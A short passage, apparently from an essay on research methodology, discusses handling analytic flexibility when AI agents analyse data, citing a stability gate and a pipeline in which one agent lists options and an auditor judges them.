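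A better approach is to enforce the rules that exclude errors, name one main analysis in advance, and also run the other defensible methods. CONFIRM's stability gate does part of this, but a claim can pass it when up to 40% of the alternative analyses disagree, so the report should include the results of those alternatives.

Someone also has to decide which alternatives to run, and a fixed list will miss some. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytic choices recovered from the AI analyses by Bertran and colleagues did not fit the predefined categories, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. To address this, the pipeline in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) has one agent list every plausible option for each choice, including options it suspects are wrong, and a separate auditor then judge which are valid.
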